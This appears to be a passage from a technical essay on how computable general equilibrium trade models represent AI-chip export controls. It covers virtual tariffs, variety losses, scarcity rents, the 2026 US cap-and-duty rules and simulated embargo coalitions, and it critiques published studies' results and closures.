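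Models of broad geopolitical splits often raise trade costs instead of banning particular goods. Felbermayr, Mahlkow and Sandkamp (2023), in *Cutting through the value chain*, simulated a decoupling of China and Russia from the European Union and the United States by doubling the non-tariff barriers between the two blocs. Imports between them almost disappeared. A little surviving trade may not matter much in a split that large, but it can matter under a chip control, because a few thousand processors can be enough to train a model.

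### The virtual tariff and the closure swap

The third translation fixes the trade flow directly and lets the model find the price. Cui, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *国际禁运联盟、供应链中断风险与我国宏观经济易损性*, a Chinese study of embargoes by different groups of countries, added a *virtual tariff* to a dynamic version of the GTAP model. In slightly simplified notation, their price equation is

$$P^{M}_{irs} = P^{CIF}_{irs}\,(1+t_{is})\,(1+t_{irs})\,(1+v_{irs})$$

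Here $i$ is the product, $r$ the exporting country and $s$ the importing country. $P^{CIF}$ is the price on arrival, including freight and insurance, and $P^M$ is the price in the importing country's market. Country $s$ charges the ordinary tariff $t_{is}$ on the product from every exporter, and may add a special tariff $t_{irs}$ against one exporter. The last term, $v_{irs}$, is the virtual tariff.

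In the closure swap, the modeller makes the trade flow exogenous and $v$, which is otherwise zero, endogenous. In the chip economy with no ordinary tariffs, $v$ is 0.93. A dynamic model recalculates $v$ every year, so the ban stays equally tight as demand grows or local producers catch up.

Unlike a real tariff, the virtual tariff brings in no revenue. Cui and colleagues point out that an embargo raises prices by administrative order, so the importing government should not receive the proceeds. Buyers still pay the higher price, however, and every payment in a CGE model needs a recipient or a matching use of resources, so the modeller must still decide where the money goes.

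### Why the flow cannot quite reach zero

Cui and colleagues describe an embargo as setting the export flow to zero and solving for the virtual tariff. With Armington demand, no such tariff exists, because the ratio of purchases from two countries stays above zero at any finite price. If the Armington elasticity $\sigma$ is 4, the price must rise by 78% to cut purchases from the embargoing country by 90% relative to those from elsewhere, by 216% to cut them by 99%, and by 462% to cut them by 99.9%. The required increase grows without limit as the cut approaches 100%. Models that solve for percentage changes have a further difficulty, because a percentage change from zero is undefined.

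The infinite price does not mean infinite harm. Suppose a country spends a share $\theta$ of its chip budget on one supplier and loses that supplier entirely, while other suppliers' prices stay the same. The cost of the imported bundle then rises by a factor of

$$(1-\theta)^{-1/(\sigma-1)}$$

Taiwan supplied 33% of mainland China's chip imports by value in 2020 and the United States supplied 5%, according to Cui and colleagues. With $\sigma = 4$, losing Taiwan raises the price of the bundle by 14% and losing the United States raises it by 1.8%. With $\sigma = 2$, the increases are 50% and 5.4%. If $\sigma$ is 1 or less, the formula no longer works because buyers cannot do without any supplier. The chip economy has the same problem. Its elasticity between chips and other inputs is 1, so it would produce nothing without chips, even though real economies functioned long before AI chips existed.

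Modellers usually avoid the problem by cutting trade to just above zero. Cui and colleagues avoid it because their data include chips in a larger electronics sector, so they model a chip embargo as a partial cut in electronics. Chips made up 51.8% of the value of China's electronics imports from the United States in 2020, so an American embargo removes about half of those imports. The model can solve this easily, but it no longer captures the prohibitive price of the banned product. With $\sigma = 4$, a 52% cut relative to other suppliers requires a price rise of only 20%, which applies equally to a controlled processor and an uncontrolled laptop.

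### Removing products from the market

The fourth way to model a ban is to remove products rather than raise their prices. Funke and Wende (2022), in *Modeling semiconductor export restrictions and the US-China trade conflict*, modelled a ban by the United States and its allies on selling a given share of chip *varieties* to China, where a variety is one firm's version of a product. Funke and Wende (2023) summarised the results in a policy brief with the same title.

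The model has three regions: the United States, China and everyone else. Each has five manufacturing sectors, which produce cutting-edge chips, lower-grade chips, other intermediate goods, low-tech final goods and high-tech final goods. Outside the chip sectors, firms differ in productivity and only the most productive export. Chip firms are equally productive, and all of them would export if governments allowed it. Buyers can easily replace one variety of lower-grade chip with another, but find this hard to do with cutting-edge chips. Each period in the model is a quarter, and firms can enter or leave the market in response to the ban.

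Funke and Wende ran four scenarios, with these effects on Chinese GDP in the year after the restrictions begin:

| Restriction on sales to China | Chinese GDP |
|---|---|
| US bans 50% of its chip varieties | about −0.3% |
| US bans 80% of its chip varieties | just over −0.6% |
| US and the rest of the world ban 80% of cutting-edge varieties | almost −1.1% |
| US bans 80% of its varieties; the rest of the world puts a 400% export tariff on its chips | about the same as the coordinated ban |

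The 50% and 80% bans are meant to cover uncertainty about enforcement. The American rules of October 2022 do not exactly match any row. They were unilateral, but the foreign direct product rule extended them to chips made in Taiwan, which this model groups with the rest of the world. For AI chips, the legal position was therefore closer to the coordinated ban than the word "unilateral" suggests.

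#### The variety effect

Buyers are worse off when a product disappears, even if the prices of the remaining products do not change. A data centre may need one processor for training and another for answering users' requests. If it can buy only one of them, it has to use that one for both tasks. Funke and Wende call the resulting increase in the effective cost of chips the *variety effect*.

In the simplest case, $n$ equally good varieties sell at the same price $p$, and buyers combine them with an elasticity of substitution $\sigma$. The cost of one unit of the bundle is

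$$P = p\,n^{-1/(\sigma-1)}$$

The arithmetic is the same as for the loss of a supplier. Removing 80% of the varieties multiplies the cost of the bundle by $5^{1/(\sigma-1)}$, where $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between varieties. The cost rises by 20% with an illustrative elasticity of 10, and by 71% with an elasticity of 4. The same ban therefore does much more harm if it covers cutting-edge chips, which are harder to substitute.

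This method sets exports of each banned product to exactly zero without needing an infinite price. It resembles a law that forbids every chip above a performance threshold, but such a law removes the best chips, while the model's ban removes a representative 80% of varieties because all chip firms in the model are equally productive. Sellers can also design around a threshold, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H800, whereas the model holds the banned share fixed.

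#### A ban compared with a 400% tariff

In the fourth scenario, the allies tax their chip exports instead of banning them. Funke and Wende applied the tariff only to exports from the rest of the world, because the US Constitution prohibits taxes on exports. They chose a rate of 400% because it makes a chip five times as expensive, so a Chinese buyer with a fixed import budget can afford 80% fewer.

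The fixed-budget assumption is important. At a constant elasticity of 5, a 38% export tax would be enough for an 80% cut, while the straight-line formula used by Bonnet and colleagues gives 16%. Readers can therefore learn little about a ban's severity from its tariff equivalent unless the study also reports the elasticity used to calculate it.

A tariff keeps every variety on the Chinese market but reduces the sales of each. A ban removes some varieties and raises sales of the rest, because buyers switch to them. Under the tariff, China avoids the loss from having fewer varieties but pays tariff revenue to foreign governments. In the simulation these two losses are about equal, so Chinese GDP falls by about the same amount either way. This result would change with the elasticity of substitution, because losing varieties does more harm when chips are harder to replace. The choice still matters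 to the imposing countries, because only the tariff brings their governments revenue.

#### Winners and losers

The United States loses too, though less than China. American chip makers sell fewer products, and some stop producing. The chips that can no longer go to China become cheaper at home, which raises the revenue of American high-tech manufacturers. In China, high-tech manufacturers shrink because they cannot get enough chips. Chinese producers of lower-grade chips earn more as buyers switch to them, even though they are part of the industry the ban is meant to hold back.

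The rest of the world gains from an American ban it does not join, because Chinese buyers turn to its cutting-edge chips. If it joins, its chip makers lose profits and some close. With only three regions, the model cannot show how these gains and losses are divided among Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Europe.

The predicted 0.6% loss from a unilateral American ban is more than thirty times the 0.018% that Cui and colleagues found for the first year of an American embargo. The variety effect may explain part of the gap, but the two models also differ in their regions, sectors and treatment of competition. To attribute the gap to how the ban is written, researchers would have to run both forms of the ban in the same model.

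### Who receives the scarcity rent

The halved-imports economy makes that comparison possible on a small scale. After the embargo, the country buys 2.5 chips at 1.93 each, although they cost only 1 to supply. The scarcity rent is the difference multiplied by the quantity:

$$(1.93 - 1)\times 2.5 = 2.33$$

Real income is output minus what the country pays foreigners for chips. Output is 96.6 regardless of who collects the rent, but the payment to foreigners is 2.5 if the rent stays in the country and 4.83 if foreigners collect it.

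| Who receives the 2.33 | Real income of the importing country | Change from 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own government, companies or resellers | 94.1 | −0.95% |
| Half domestic, half foreign recipients | 92.9 | −2.2% |
| Foreign sellers, smugglers or governments | 91.8 | −3.4% |
| Nobody, because the chips melt | 91.8 | −3.4% |

Moving the rent abroad more than triples the importer's loss from the embargo. The proportional increase is larger for a mild restriction. If imports fall by only 10%, the loss is 0.03% when the rent stays at home and 0.5% when it goes abroad, because buyers pay the higher price on every chip they still import.

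Real GDP at base-year prices falls by 0.95% whoever collects the rent, so a study that reports only GDP can leave out most of the importer's loss.

A partial ban can be profitable for the exporting country. Sellers who keep the whole rent receive 4.83 for 2.5 chips, almost as much as the 5 they used to receive for twice as many, and they save the cost of making the rest. Under a real control, the legal seller may get none of this rent. If Nvidia may not sell a chip to China, the premium goes to whoever can get one across the border. Whether the money stays in China depends on whether it goes to, say, a reseller in Shenzhen or a broker in Singapore. Smugglers also spend some of it on detours, false paperwork and shell companies, which uses up resources. Ideally, a model would divide the price increase between income and waste, but smuggling leaves few records from which to estimate the shares.

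### The 2026 rules as a quota with a tax

The January 2026 rules cap shipments of the H200 and similar chips to China at half of those to American customers, and add a charge that is legally an import duty. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a presidential proclamation published in the Federal Register, set a duty of 25% of customs value on certain advanced chips, but exempted those for American data centres, repairs, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses. It also ruled out *drawback*, the usual refund of import duty when a product leaves the country. The importer of a chip that passes through the United States on its way to China therefore pays the duty and cannot reclaim it.

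The proclamation's 25% tariff is economically close to a tax on exports to China. A model should apply it only to chips in transit, because an ordinary 25% tariff on American chip imports would raise costs for American data centres, which the proclamation exempts.

Let $X_C$ be shipments to China, $X_U$ shipments to American customers and $P_0$ the price before the duty. The rules then become

$$P_C = 1.25\,P_0\,(1+v)$$

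$$X_C \le 0.5\,X_U, \qquad v \ge 0, \qquad v\,(0.5\,X_U - X_C) = 0$$

The last condition means that the virtual tariff $v$ is zero unless China buys everything the cap allows. When the cap starts to bind, the closure switches automatically from a fixed price and an adjusting quantity to a fixed quantity and an adjusting price. The equations omit the cost of the detour and the laboratory tests, which should enter the model as an iceberg cost.

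In the chip economy, the 25% duty alone would reduce imports from 5 units to 3.95, so a cap above 3.95 would have no further effect. The US Treasury would collect 0.99, and the importing country's real income would fall by 1.2%.

If American customers buy 5 units, the cap is 2.5. The price in the importing country is then 1.93, the same as without the duty, because the cap already determines how many chips arrive. The duty only changes who gets the rent. The Treasury takes 0.25 per chip, or 0.63 in total, leaving 1.70. The importing country loses 3.4% if foreign sellers get the remainder, and 1.6% if its own companies can buy at 1.25. The tighter cap also reduces the Treasury's revenue by about a third compared with the duty alone.

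Under the cap, each additional chip sold to an American customer allows the seller to send another half chip to China. If the seller keeps the remaining rent of 0.68 per chip, that permission is worth 0.34, which gives the seller a reason to offer American buyers a discount. A simulation that enters the cap as a fixed number of chips omits this incentive. The incentive would be weak if factories were at full capacity, because the seller would have no additional chips to offer.

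The American cap does not seem to have been the binding limit in 2026. In July, Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By August, China was admitting some chips under its own case-by-case import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each Chinese company was understood to have an American allowance of up to 100,000 units, but that most of these had to stay outside the mainland.

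A second quota, set by the importing country, needs its own constraint in the model. The lower of the two quotas determines how many chips arrive. Import licences give Chinese companies a better chance of keeping the rent. If they pay the American price plus the duty, the loss is 1.6%, as in the example. If Nvidia can charge them what the chips are worth in China, the loss is again 3.4%, even though Beijing set the limit.

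The quota-with-a-tax version also assumes that somebody wants to sell. When Nvidia stopped its licensed shipments in November, it left data-centre revenue from China out of its forecast for the next quarter (Betz 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). While Nvidia's sales to China are zero, the duty on its chips raises no revenue, and doubling the American cap would not increase its shipments.

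## What a simulated chip embargo does to third countries, sectors and prices

How much an embargo hurts China depends on which other suppliers join it. Cui and colleagues added the virtual tariff to a dynamic GTAP model and designed their simulations to examine this. Their tables cover GDP, welfare, trade, jobs and industries in enough detail to trace how the damage spreads and check some of the numbers against each other.

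### Five coalitions

Cui and colleagues merged the database's 141 regions into 13 and its 65 sectors into 12. They fitted the model to the years 2014 to 2019 and based most of the later baseline on forecasts that the International Monetary Fund published in April 2022. In every simulation, the embargo on mainland China starts in 2023 and is still in force in 2030. The coalition grows in five steps:

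- S1: the United States alone
- S2: S1 plus Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand
- S3: S2 plus Japan and India
- S4: S3 plus South Korea and Taiwan
- S5: every supplier in the world

Cui and colleagues model each region's chip ban as a cut in its electronics exports to China, equal to the share of those exports that were chips in 2020 trade statistics. The share was 80% for Taiwan, 70% for South Korea, 54% for the Southeast Asian countries of ASEAN, 52% for the United States, 34% for Japan and 17% for the European Union. Even in S5, about half of China's electronics imports continue.

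| Real GDP in 2023, % difference from baseline | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | −0.018 | −0.019 | −0.065 | −0.314 | −0.489 |
| United States | −0.054 | −0.054 | −0.051 | −0.055 | −0.041 |
| Japan | +0.008 | +0.008 | −0.217 | −0.268 | −0.258 |
| Taiwan | +0.022 | +0.024 | +0.107 | −1.463 | −1.466 |
| South Korea | +0.015 | +0.016 | +0.067 | −1.054 | −1.075 |
| ASEAN | +0.003 | +0.004 | +0.024 | +0.144 | −0.290 |
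| European Union | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.002 | +0.006 | −0.023 |

S2 is almost identical to S1 because the four additional members sold China only about $0.5 billion of chips in 2020. China's losses become substantial when South Korea and Taiwan join, since those two sold it $201 billion.

The study's conclusion that an American-led embargo hurts China more than the United States holds for the larger coalitions but not for S1, where the United States loses three times as large a share of its GDP as China. The US welfare loss in S1, measured by equivalent variation, is also slightly larger, at $3.8 billion against China's $3.3 billion.

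China's losses rise almost in proportion to the value of the chips it can no longer buy. The American ban removes $19.6 billion of chips and lowers China's GDP by 0.09% per $100 billion removed. Moving from S4 to S5 removes another $133 billion, from the last remaining suppliers, and lowers GDP by 0.13% per $100 billion. This is suspicious because one would expect losing its last foreign chips to hurt a country far more than losing its first. The model produces no such jump because imports of other electronics continue and substitute for the missing chips.

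China could lose more than the 0.489% estimated by Cui and colleagues if it could buy no foreign chips at all, because the ease of substitution in their model biases the results downward. They describe their results as an upper bound because their embargo covers all chips, whereas a real one would probably target advanced chips. That is a fair point only about how much trade the embargo removes.

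### Sales that move and sales that disappear

In S1, American electronics exports to China fall by 53%, and most other regions sell China about 1% more. Other suppliers already sell China so much that this small increase replaces about a third of the lost American sales. At 2020 trade values, American companies lose about $20 billion of sales, but China's total electronics imports fall by only $13 billion, or 1.8%.

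Trade diversion offsets less of an embargo when the coalition is large. In S4, ASEAN and the European Union each increase their electronics exports to China by about 19%, yet China's electronics imports still fall by 27%. Non-members replace a little over a fifth of the lost trade. S5 has no non-members, and imports fall by 51%.

When only the United States imposes a ban, countries that stay out gain little. Taiwan's welfare rises by $0.16 billion and South Korea's by $0.26 billion. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, published much larger figures, but they measure sales, only part of which would be additional income. It estimated that American chip companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in a complete split from the Chinese market, of which South Korean companies would pick up $21 billion, European ones $15 billion, Taiwanese ones $14 billion and Japanese ones $12 billion.

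Joining the coalition is expensive for the economies that make the chips. In S4, Taiwan's electronics output falls by 27% and South Korea's by 23%. Their total exports fall by 5.2% and 3.9%, respectively. Their imports fall further, by 8.2% and 5.8%, as incomes drop. Taiwan's annual welfare loss grows from $11.7 billion in the first year to $17.3 billion by 2030, and South Korea's grows from $18.7 billion to $28.7 billion. Cui and colleagues attribute this growth to Chinese buyers finding other suppliers or turning to domestic ones.

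### Dearer inputs in China

Electronics is the only Chinese industry in the model that grows under the embargo. Its output rises by 0.4% in S1, 5.1% in S4 and 9.5% in S5, because the embargo removes foreign competitors from the Chinese market. Chinese electronics companies shift sales to domestic customers, and their exports fall by 15% in S5.

The embargo raises costs for everyone who buys electronics in China. The most exposed industry is electrical equipment, which spends 8.3% of the value of its output on electronics. Agriculture, mining, textiles and heavy industry each spend less than 1%. If electronics prices rose by 10%, an equipment maker's costs would rise by about 0.8% and a steelmaker's by less than 0.1%. Output of electrical equipment falls by 0.06% in S1, 1.2% in S4 and 2.0% in S5. In S5, the industry's exports fall by 7.1% and China's imports of electrical equipment rise by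 5.1%.

Output of textiles and leather falls by 1.7% in S5, almost as much as that of electrical equipment. The fall in China's trade probably explains this, since these industries use so few chips that higher input prices can hardly be the reason. A country that imports much less will also export less, unless it lends the difference to foreigners. China's imports fall by 8.8% in S5 and its exports by 8.0%, and some of the lost exports come from industries that have nothing to do with chips. The growing electronics industry also competes with these industries for workers and capital.

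The GTAP data put chip makers and server builders in the same sector, but an embargo affects them in opposite ways. Chip makers gain when their foreign competitors leave, while server builders lose their best components. The 5.1% growth of Chinese electronics in S4 combines both effects, so it doesn't show whether China would build more AI servers or fewer. In Funke and Wende's model, which separates the two groups, China's high-tech manufacturers shrank.

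Another dynamic GTAP study, Gu and Cheong's *Impact of the chips act on the GVC participation of China’s electronics* (2024), found an effect of the opposite sign for the sector. It simulated the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip manufacturing in the United States. China's electronics output was 2.95% below the baseline by 2040, and its electronics exports were 3.5% lower. The two results are compatible because a subsidy strengthens China's competitors, while an embargo keeps them out of the Chinese market. Pooling such studies to estimate "the effect of American chip policy on Chinese electronics" would average two different policies.

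### Prices and the terms of trade

Cui and colleagues publish neither price changes nor the virtual tariffs their model calculated, but the trade flows give a rough idea of both. In S4, China buys 81% less electronics from Taiwan and about 19% more from ASEAN, so purchases from Taiwan fall by 84% relative to those from ASEAN. With an Armington elasticity of 4, this requires the price of Taiwanese electronics in China to rise by 59% relative to ASEAN electronics. With an elasticity of 8, it requires a 26% rise. Both figures are averages for all Taiwanese electronics and understate the rise for a banned AI processor.

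In S4, where the European Union stays out of the embargo, trade diversion raises its electronics output by 2.3% and its GDP edges up, but its welfare falls by $1.3 billion. The terms of trade probably explain this loss. Europeans produce slightly more but can buy less with what they earn, most likely because Chinese goods have become more expensive.

The distinction between GDP and welfare also undermines one of the study's main conclusions. Cui and colleagues infer that a larger coalition shifts the cost from the United States to its allies, because American GDP falls by 0.054% when the United States acts alone (S1) and by only 0.041% when every supplier joins (S5). The allies do bear most of the additional cost, but the welfare loss to American households also nearly doubles, from $3.8 billion in S1 to $7.5 billion in S5. A worldwide embargo does help American electronics makers, whose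 output rises by 0.1% instead of falling by 1.8%, because their Chinese competitors export less.

In other models, a country can gain by restricting its own exports. *Evaluation of the Impacts of Trade Restrictions between China and Japan* (Takeda, Higashida and Yomogida, 2024) simulates limits on the quantity of goods traded between the two countries. Limits on all manufactured goods reduced the GDP of the country that imposed them, but sometimes raised its welfare by improving its terms of trade. When either country alone limited its exports of computers and electronics, its welfare rose in the short run, though by less in Japan than in China. The paper models the short run with a lower elasticity of substitution between domestic and imported goods, so buyers have more difficulty avoiding the higher price.

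Taiwan and South Korea get no such benefit in S4. A complete ban leaves no chip sales that could earn a higher price, and exporters receive no revenue from the virtual tariff on the remaining electronics.

The results for 2030 need more caution than those for 2023. Between those years, China's GDP loss in S4 shrinks by a quarter, from 0.314% to 0.234%, but its welfare loss shrinks by more than half, from $53.6 billion to $24.3 billion. Cui and colleagues attribute both changes to growing chip production in China. That should reduce both losses, but it doesn't explain why the welfare loss shrinks so much more. The terms of trade or income from foreign investments must account for the difference, but the tables don't show how much each contributes.

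Some of the 2030 figures also look like mistakes. The effect on world GDP is 0.000% in all five scenarios, although China, the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea all lose in S4 and S5. The world's welfare loss is $9.8 billion in S1 but only $5.2 billion in S2, where four more countries join the same embargo and GDP hardly changes anywhere.

### Taiwan's missing workers

The most striking number in the study is Taiwan's 1.463% loss of GDP in S4, more than four times China's loss in percentage terms. It comes with a 2.74% fall in employment, or about 316,000 jobs. A standard piece of growth accounting shows how closely the two are connected. If $s_L$ is labour's share of national income and $s_K$ is capital's share, then

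$$\frac{\Delta Y}{Y} \approx s_L\,\frac{\Delta L}{L} + s_K\,\frac{\Delta K}{K} + \text{changes in efficiency}$$

Employees' pay is a little under half of Taiwan's GDP, and adding the earnings of the self-employed brings labour's share, $s_L$, to roughly half. The missing workers account for 1.37 percentage points of the 1.46% loss if $s_L = 0.5$, and 1.23 points if $s_L = 0.45$.

Applying a labour share of one half to every economy is crude, but it reveals a pattern:

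| S4 in 2023, % | GDP | Employment | GDP change due to employment | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | −1.46 | −2.74 | −1.37 | −0.09 |
| South Korea | −1.05 | −1.85 | −0.93 | −0.13 |
| Japan | −0.27 | −0.54 | −0.27 | 0.00 |
| United States | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| ASEAN | +0.14 | +0.27 | +0.14 | +0.01 |
| China | −0.31 | −0.13 | −0.07 | −0.25 |

Outside China, most of the change in GDP comes from a change in the number of people employed, both for ASEAN's gain and for the allies' losses. But about four-fifths of China's loss has other causes, as one would expect in the country cut off from the chips.

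Cui and colleagues cannot have used the usual GTAP closure, which fixes employment, because employment changes in all their scenarios. They describe foreign investment, the growth of the capital stock and the virtual tariff, but not what determines wages or employment. They may have fixed the real wage or let labour supply respond to it. China's results fit a responsive labour supply better, because employment in the simulation falls by less than half as much as GDP, whereas in the one-good chip economy with a fixed wage it fell by more than GDP.

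The missing rule determines who loses most. If everyone who lost a job found another one, the remainders in the table suggest that Taiwan's GDP would fall by 0.1% or 0.2% and China's by about 0.25%. The study's warning that Taiwan and South Korea would suffer more than China would then no longer hold for GDP. These remainders are approximate, because workers who moved to other industries would also change wages, prices and trade. Taiwan would still lose income, since its engineers would have to accept lower pay and its exports would earn less. But most of the difference between Taiwan's 1.46% and a figure from a standard GTAP study comes from their different assumptions about the labour market.

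It seems reasonable to let employment fall in the first year. An industry that loses over a quarter of its output will lay people off, and a chip engineer in Hsinchu, the centre of Taiwan's chip industry, may need months to find other work. Job losses lasting until 2030 are much harder to believe. The study reports employment only for 2023, but Taiwan's GDP loss in 2030 is still 1.378%. Either most of those workers remain jobless for seven years, or Taiwan's capital stock has shrunk enough to keep GDP down after they find work.

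### What subsidies do in the model

Cui and colleagues also tested whether China could soften the embargo's effects by subsidising its electronics industry. They added subsidies of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the industry's value added to S4.

| S4 with a subsidy of | GDP 2023 | GDP 2030 | Electronics output 2023 | Welfare 2023 | Welfare 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.31% | −0.23% | +5.1% | −$57.4bn | −$24.3bn |
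| 10% | −0.26% | −0.17% | +5.9% | −$56.7bn | −$17.6bn |
| 30% | −0.14% | −0.05% | +7.3% | −$55.4bn | −$4.3bn |

The largest subsidy removes more than half of the first-year GDP loss, but it improves welfare much less. The GDP gain of 0.17 percentage points is worth about $30 billion in an economy of China's size, while welfare rises by only $2.1 billion in the first year. Most of the additional production evidently does not become income that Chinese residents can spend or save. One possible reason is that subsidised companies charge lower prices abroad, which worsens China's terms of trade.

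Even the $2.1 billion is doubtful, because two of the study's tables give different figures for China's unsubsidised loss in S4 in the same year. The main welfare table gives $53.6 billion and the subsidy table gives $57.4 billion. The first figure is consistent with the study's world total, and the second fits the smooth progression of the subsidy runs, so the tables probably come from slightly different simulations. The $3.8 billion gap is larger than the first-year welfare gain from any of the subsidies.

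The comparison also lacks a control, because Cui and colleagues did not report a run with the subsidy and no embargo. If a 30% subsidy would also raise China's GDP by 0.17% without an embargo, the gain is not specific to the embargo. In a competitive economy with full employment and no other distortions, such a subsidy reduces welfare, because it pays companies to make goods worth less than they cost. The high price of scarce chips already gives companies a reason to expand. Some of the benefit in these runs may therefore come from putting unemployed people to work, in which case it would depend on the unexplained labour market rule.

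### Why the American ban costs thirty times more elsewhere

An American ban costs China just over 0.6% of GDP in Funke and Wende's model and 0.018% in S1. The two models' results for worldwide bans help to narrow down the cause of the gap. When all suppliers withhold chips, Funke and Wende put the loss at almost 1.1%, against 0.489% in S5. The gap shrinks from more than thirtyfold to about twofold. (It is not an exact match, since their worldwide ban covers 80% of cutting-edge chips, while S5 covers chips of every kind.)

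The models' estimates differ moderately on how much China needs foreign chips, but much more on how much it needs American ones. The American ban causes less than 4% of the damage of a worldwide ban in S1, but more than half in Funke and Wende's model.

The simulated effects depend heavily on which chips count as American. Cui and colleagues used customs statistics, which count Nvidia's TSMC-made processors as Taiwanese and put American chip sales to China at only $19.6 billion in 2020. According to a Federal Reserve research note (2025), Taiwan had 52% of the world's capacity for cutting-edge chips in the third quarter of 2023, South Korea had 18% and the United States had 15%. ITIF estimates that American companies would lose $77 billion of sales, about four times the customs figure. The years and methods differ, but the customs figure is clearly the narrower measure of American companies'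 sales. S1 therefore simulates a ban on chips shipped from the United States, under which Nvidia's Taiwanese-made processors would remain on sale.

The rest of the difference between the two estimates comes from how easily buyers can replace American products. In S1, Chinese buyers replace American electronics with an average mix of electronics from other countries, and other suppliers can expand without a capacity limit. In Funke and Wende's model, the variety effect makes losing each cutting-edge chip costly even if a Korean company offers another. At China's 2020 GDP of $14.7 trillion, the loss in S1 is $2.6 billion, or about 14 cents for each dollar of chips the United States stops shipping. The 0.6% loss in Funke and Wende's model is $88 billion, more than four times the value of all the chips the United States shipped to China that year.

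The loss can exceed the value of the missing goods, because a data centre without processors also wastes its building, power supply and staff. But this requires buyers to have very poor alternatives, which is more plausible for AI chips than for the memory and simple components in the customs data. S1 is too narrow to represent the actual American controls, which also cover chips made in Taiwan. S4 is too broad, because it bans every Taiwanese and Korean chip, including those that companies may still sell to China.

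### Machines, gallium and germanium

In the five scenarios, China buys from other suppliers and makes more chips itself, but it does not retaliate. In reality, it has restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in specialised chips. China is the leading producer of both. *The global economic impact of the Sino-U.S. technology game* (Cui, Jiang and Duan, 2026) extends the analysis to these controls.

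Ma, Yu and Yan (2023), in *The Economic Effect of the Japan Control of Semiconductor Export to China*, had already simulated a similar exchange between China and Japan. Japan began restricting exports of 23 types of advanced chip-making equipment in July 2023, and China's controls on the two metals followed on 1 August. In their GTAP model, which had 8 regions and 8 sectors, Japan's controls reduced GDP, welfare and trade in both countries, and China's response made both countries' welfare losses larger. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *中美贸易摩擦的国际经济影响评估*, had found much the same for the US–China tariff dispute, in which Chinese retaliation hurt the United States but also harmed China further.

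South Korea's result resembles Europe's in S4. Ma and colleagues found that South Korea, Taiwan and ASEAN gained considerable exports as trade moved away from China and Japan, yet South Korea had the largest welfare loss of any region outside the dispute. Its factories may have paid more for materials, and additional exports do not make a country richer if its import prices rise faster.

Restricting equipment also takes longer to have an effect than restricting chips. A chip embargo affects a data centre at its next order. A chip plant that cannot buy new machines keeps running its old ones, and the loss appears later as capacity the company didn't build. Ma and colleagues projected their database to 2023, the year the controls began, so their simulation is poorly suited to capturing this delayed effect.

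The best-known estimate of what Chinese retaliation would cost the United States comes from a different kind of model. The US Geological Survey's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024) estimated that a complete cut-off of both metals would reduce American GDP by $3.4 billion, with a range from $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion. The central figure is about 0.01% of GDP, roughly a fifth of the US loss from its own embargo in S1. According to Semiconductor Today, the agency expected gallium prices to rise by more than 150% and germanium prices by 26%, with chip manufacturers bearing over 40% of the loss.

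China did ban sales of both metals to the United States in December 2024, and suspended the ban from 7 November 2025 until 27 November 2026. *Sand Slipping Through Fingers* (2026), a case study by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, reports that prices rose by more than 200% but American industry did not use less of the metals. Companies evidently paid the higher price and kept producing. The metals make up such a small part of a chip's cost that their price can rise severely with negligible loss of output.

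## Saving, investment and the trade balance

The one-good chip economy pays for its chips with exports of equal value, so its trade always balances. Real countries can sell more than they buy, or less, and a multi-country model needs a rule for how an embargo changes the difference. National accounting supplies one constraint. A country's income $Y$ equals its consumption $C$ (by households and government together) plus investment $I$ and exports $X$, minus imports $M$. Saving $S$ is the income that the country does not consume. Leaving out income from foreign assets, this gives

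$$Y = C + I + X - M, \qquad S = Y - C, \qquad \text{so} \qquad S - I = X - M$$

A country that saves $300 billion and invests $200 billion at home has a trade surplus of $100 billion, which it lends to foreigners. This identity holds however a country adjusts to an embargo, so it cannot be used to predict the adjustment. If Taiwan loses $10 billion of chip exports, it can export $10 billion more of other goods, import $10 billion less, or accept a smaller surplus. A smaller surplus requires Taiwan to save less or invest more. The modeller's choice of closure determines which of these happens in the model.

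### Four rules for the trade balance

In *Modelling Trade and Other Economic Interactions Between Countries in Baseline Projections*, Bekkers, Antimiani, Carrico and colleagues (2020) found relative consensus among modellers about Armington demand but very different treatments of the trade balance.

The simplest rule is to fix the trade balance. If households save a fixed share of their income, investment then has to absorb any change in saving. Alternatively, the modeller can fix investment as well and let the saving rate adjust. Yuan and Burfisher (2021), in *Comparing Trade Balance Closures in the GTAP-Recursive Dynamic (GTAP-RD) Model Framework*, compare the first version to monetary policy and the second to fiscal policy. It also matters whether the balance is fixed in dollars or as a share of income, because a surplus fixed in dollars shrinks relative to a growing economy.

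Under the rate-of-return rule, the default in the dynamic GTAP model, investors send money wherever they expect it to earn more. A fictitious global bank collects the world's saving and distributes it so that expected returns change by the same percentage everywhere. The expected return in a region is

$$R^{e} = R\left(\frac{K_{\text{end}}}{K_{\text{start}}}\right)^{-\varphi}$$

where $R$ is the current return after depreciation, the two $K$s are the capital stock at the end and the start of the year, and $\varphi$ measures how fast investors expect returns to fall as capital accumulates. Suppose a chip ban lowers Taiwan's current return by 2% relative to returns elsewhere, for example from 10% to 9.8%, and a year's investment equals 8% of the capital stock. If $\varphi = 10$, Taiwan's capital stock must end the year 0.2% smaller than it otherwise would, which requires 2.5% less investment.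 If $\varphi = 1$, it requires 25% less. Two studies can therefore use the same rule and still disagree about how much capital leaves.

A third rule gives each region a fixed share of world investment, whatever happens to returns. Unlike a rule that fixes the trade balance, this one ties Taiwan's investment to the world total, so if Taiwan saves less, its trade balance falls by almost as much.

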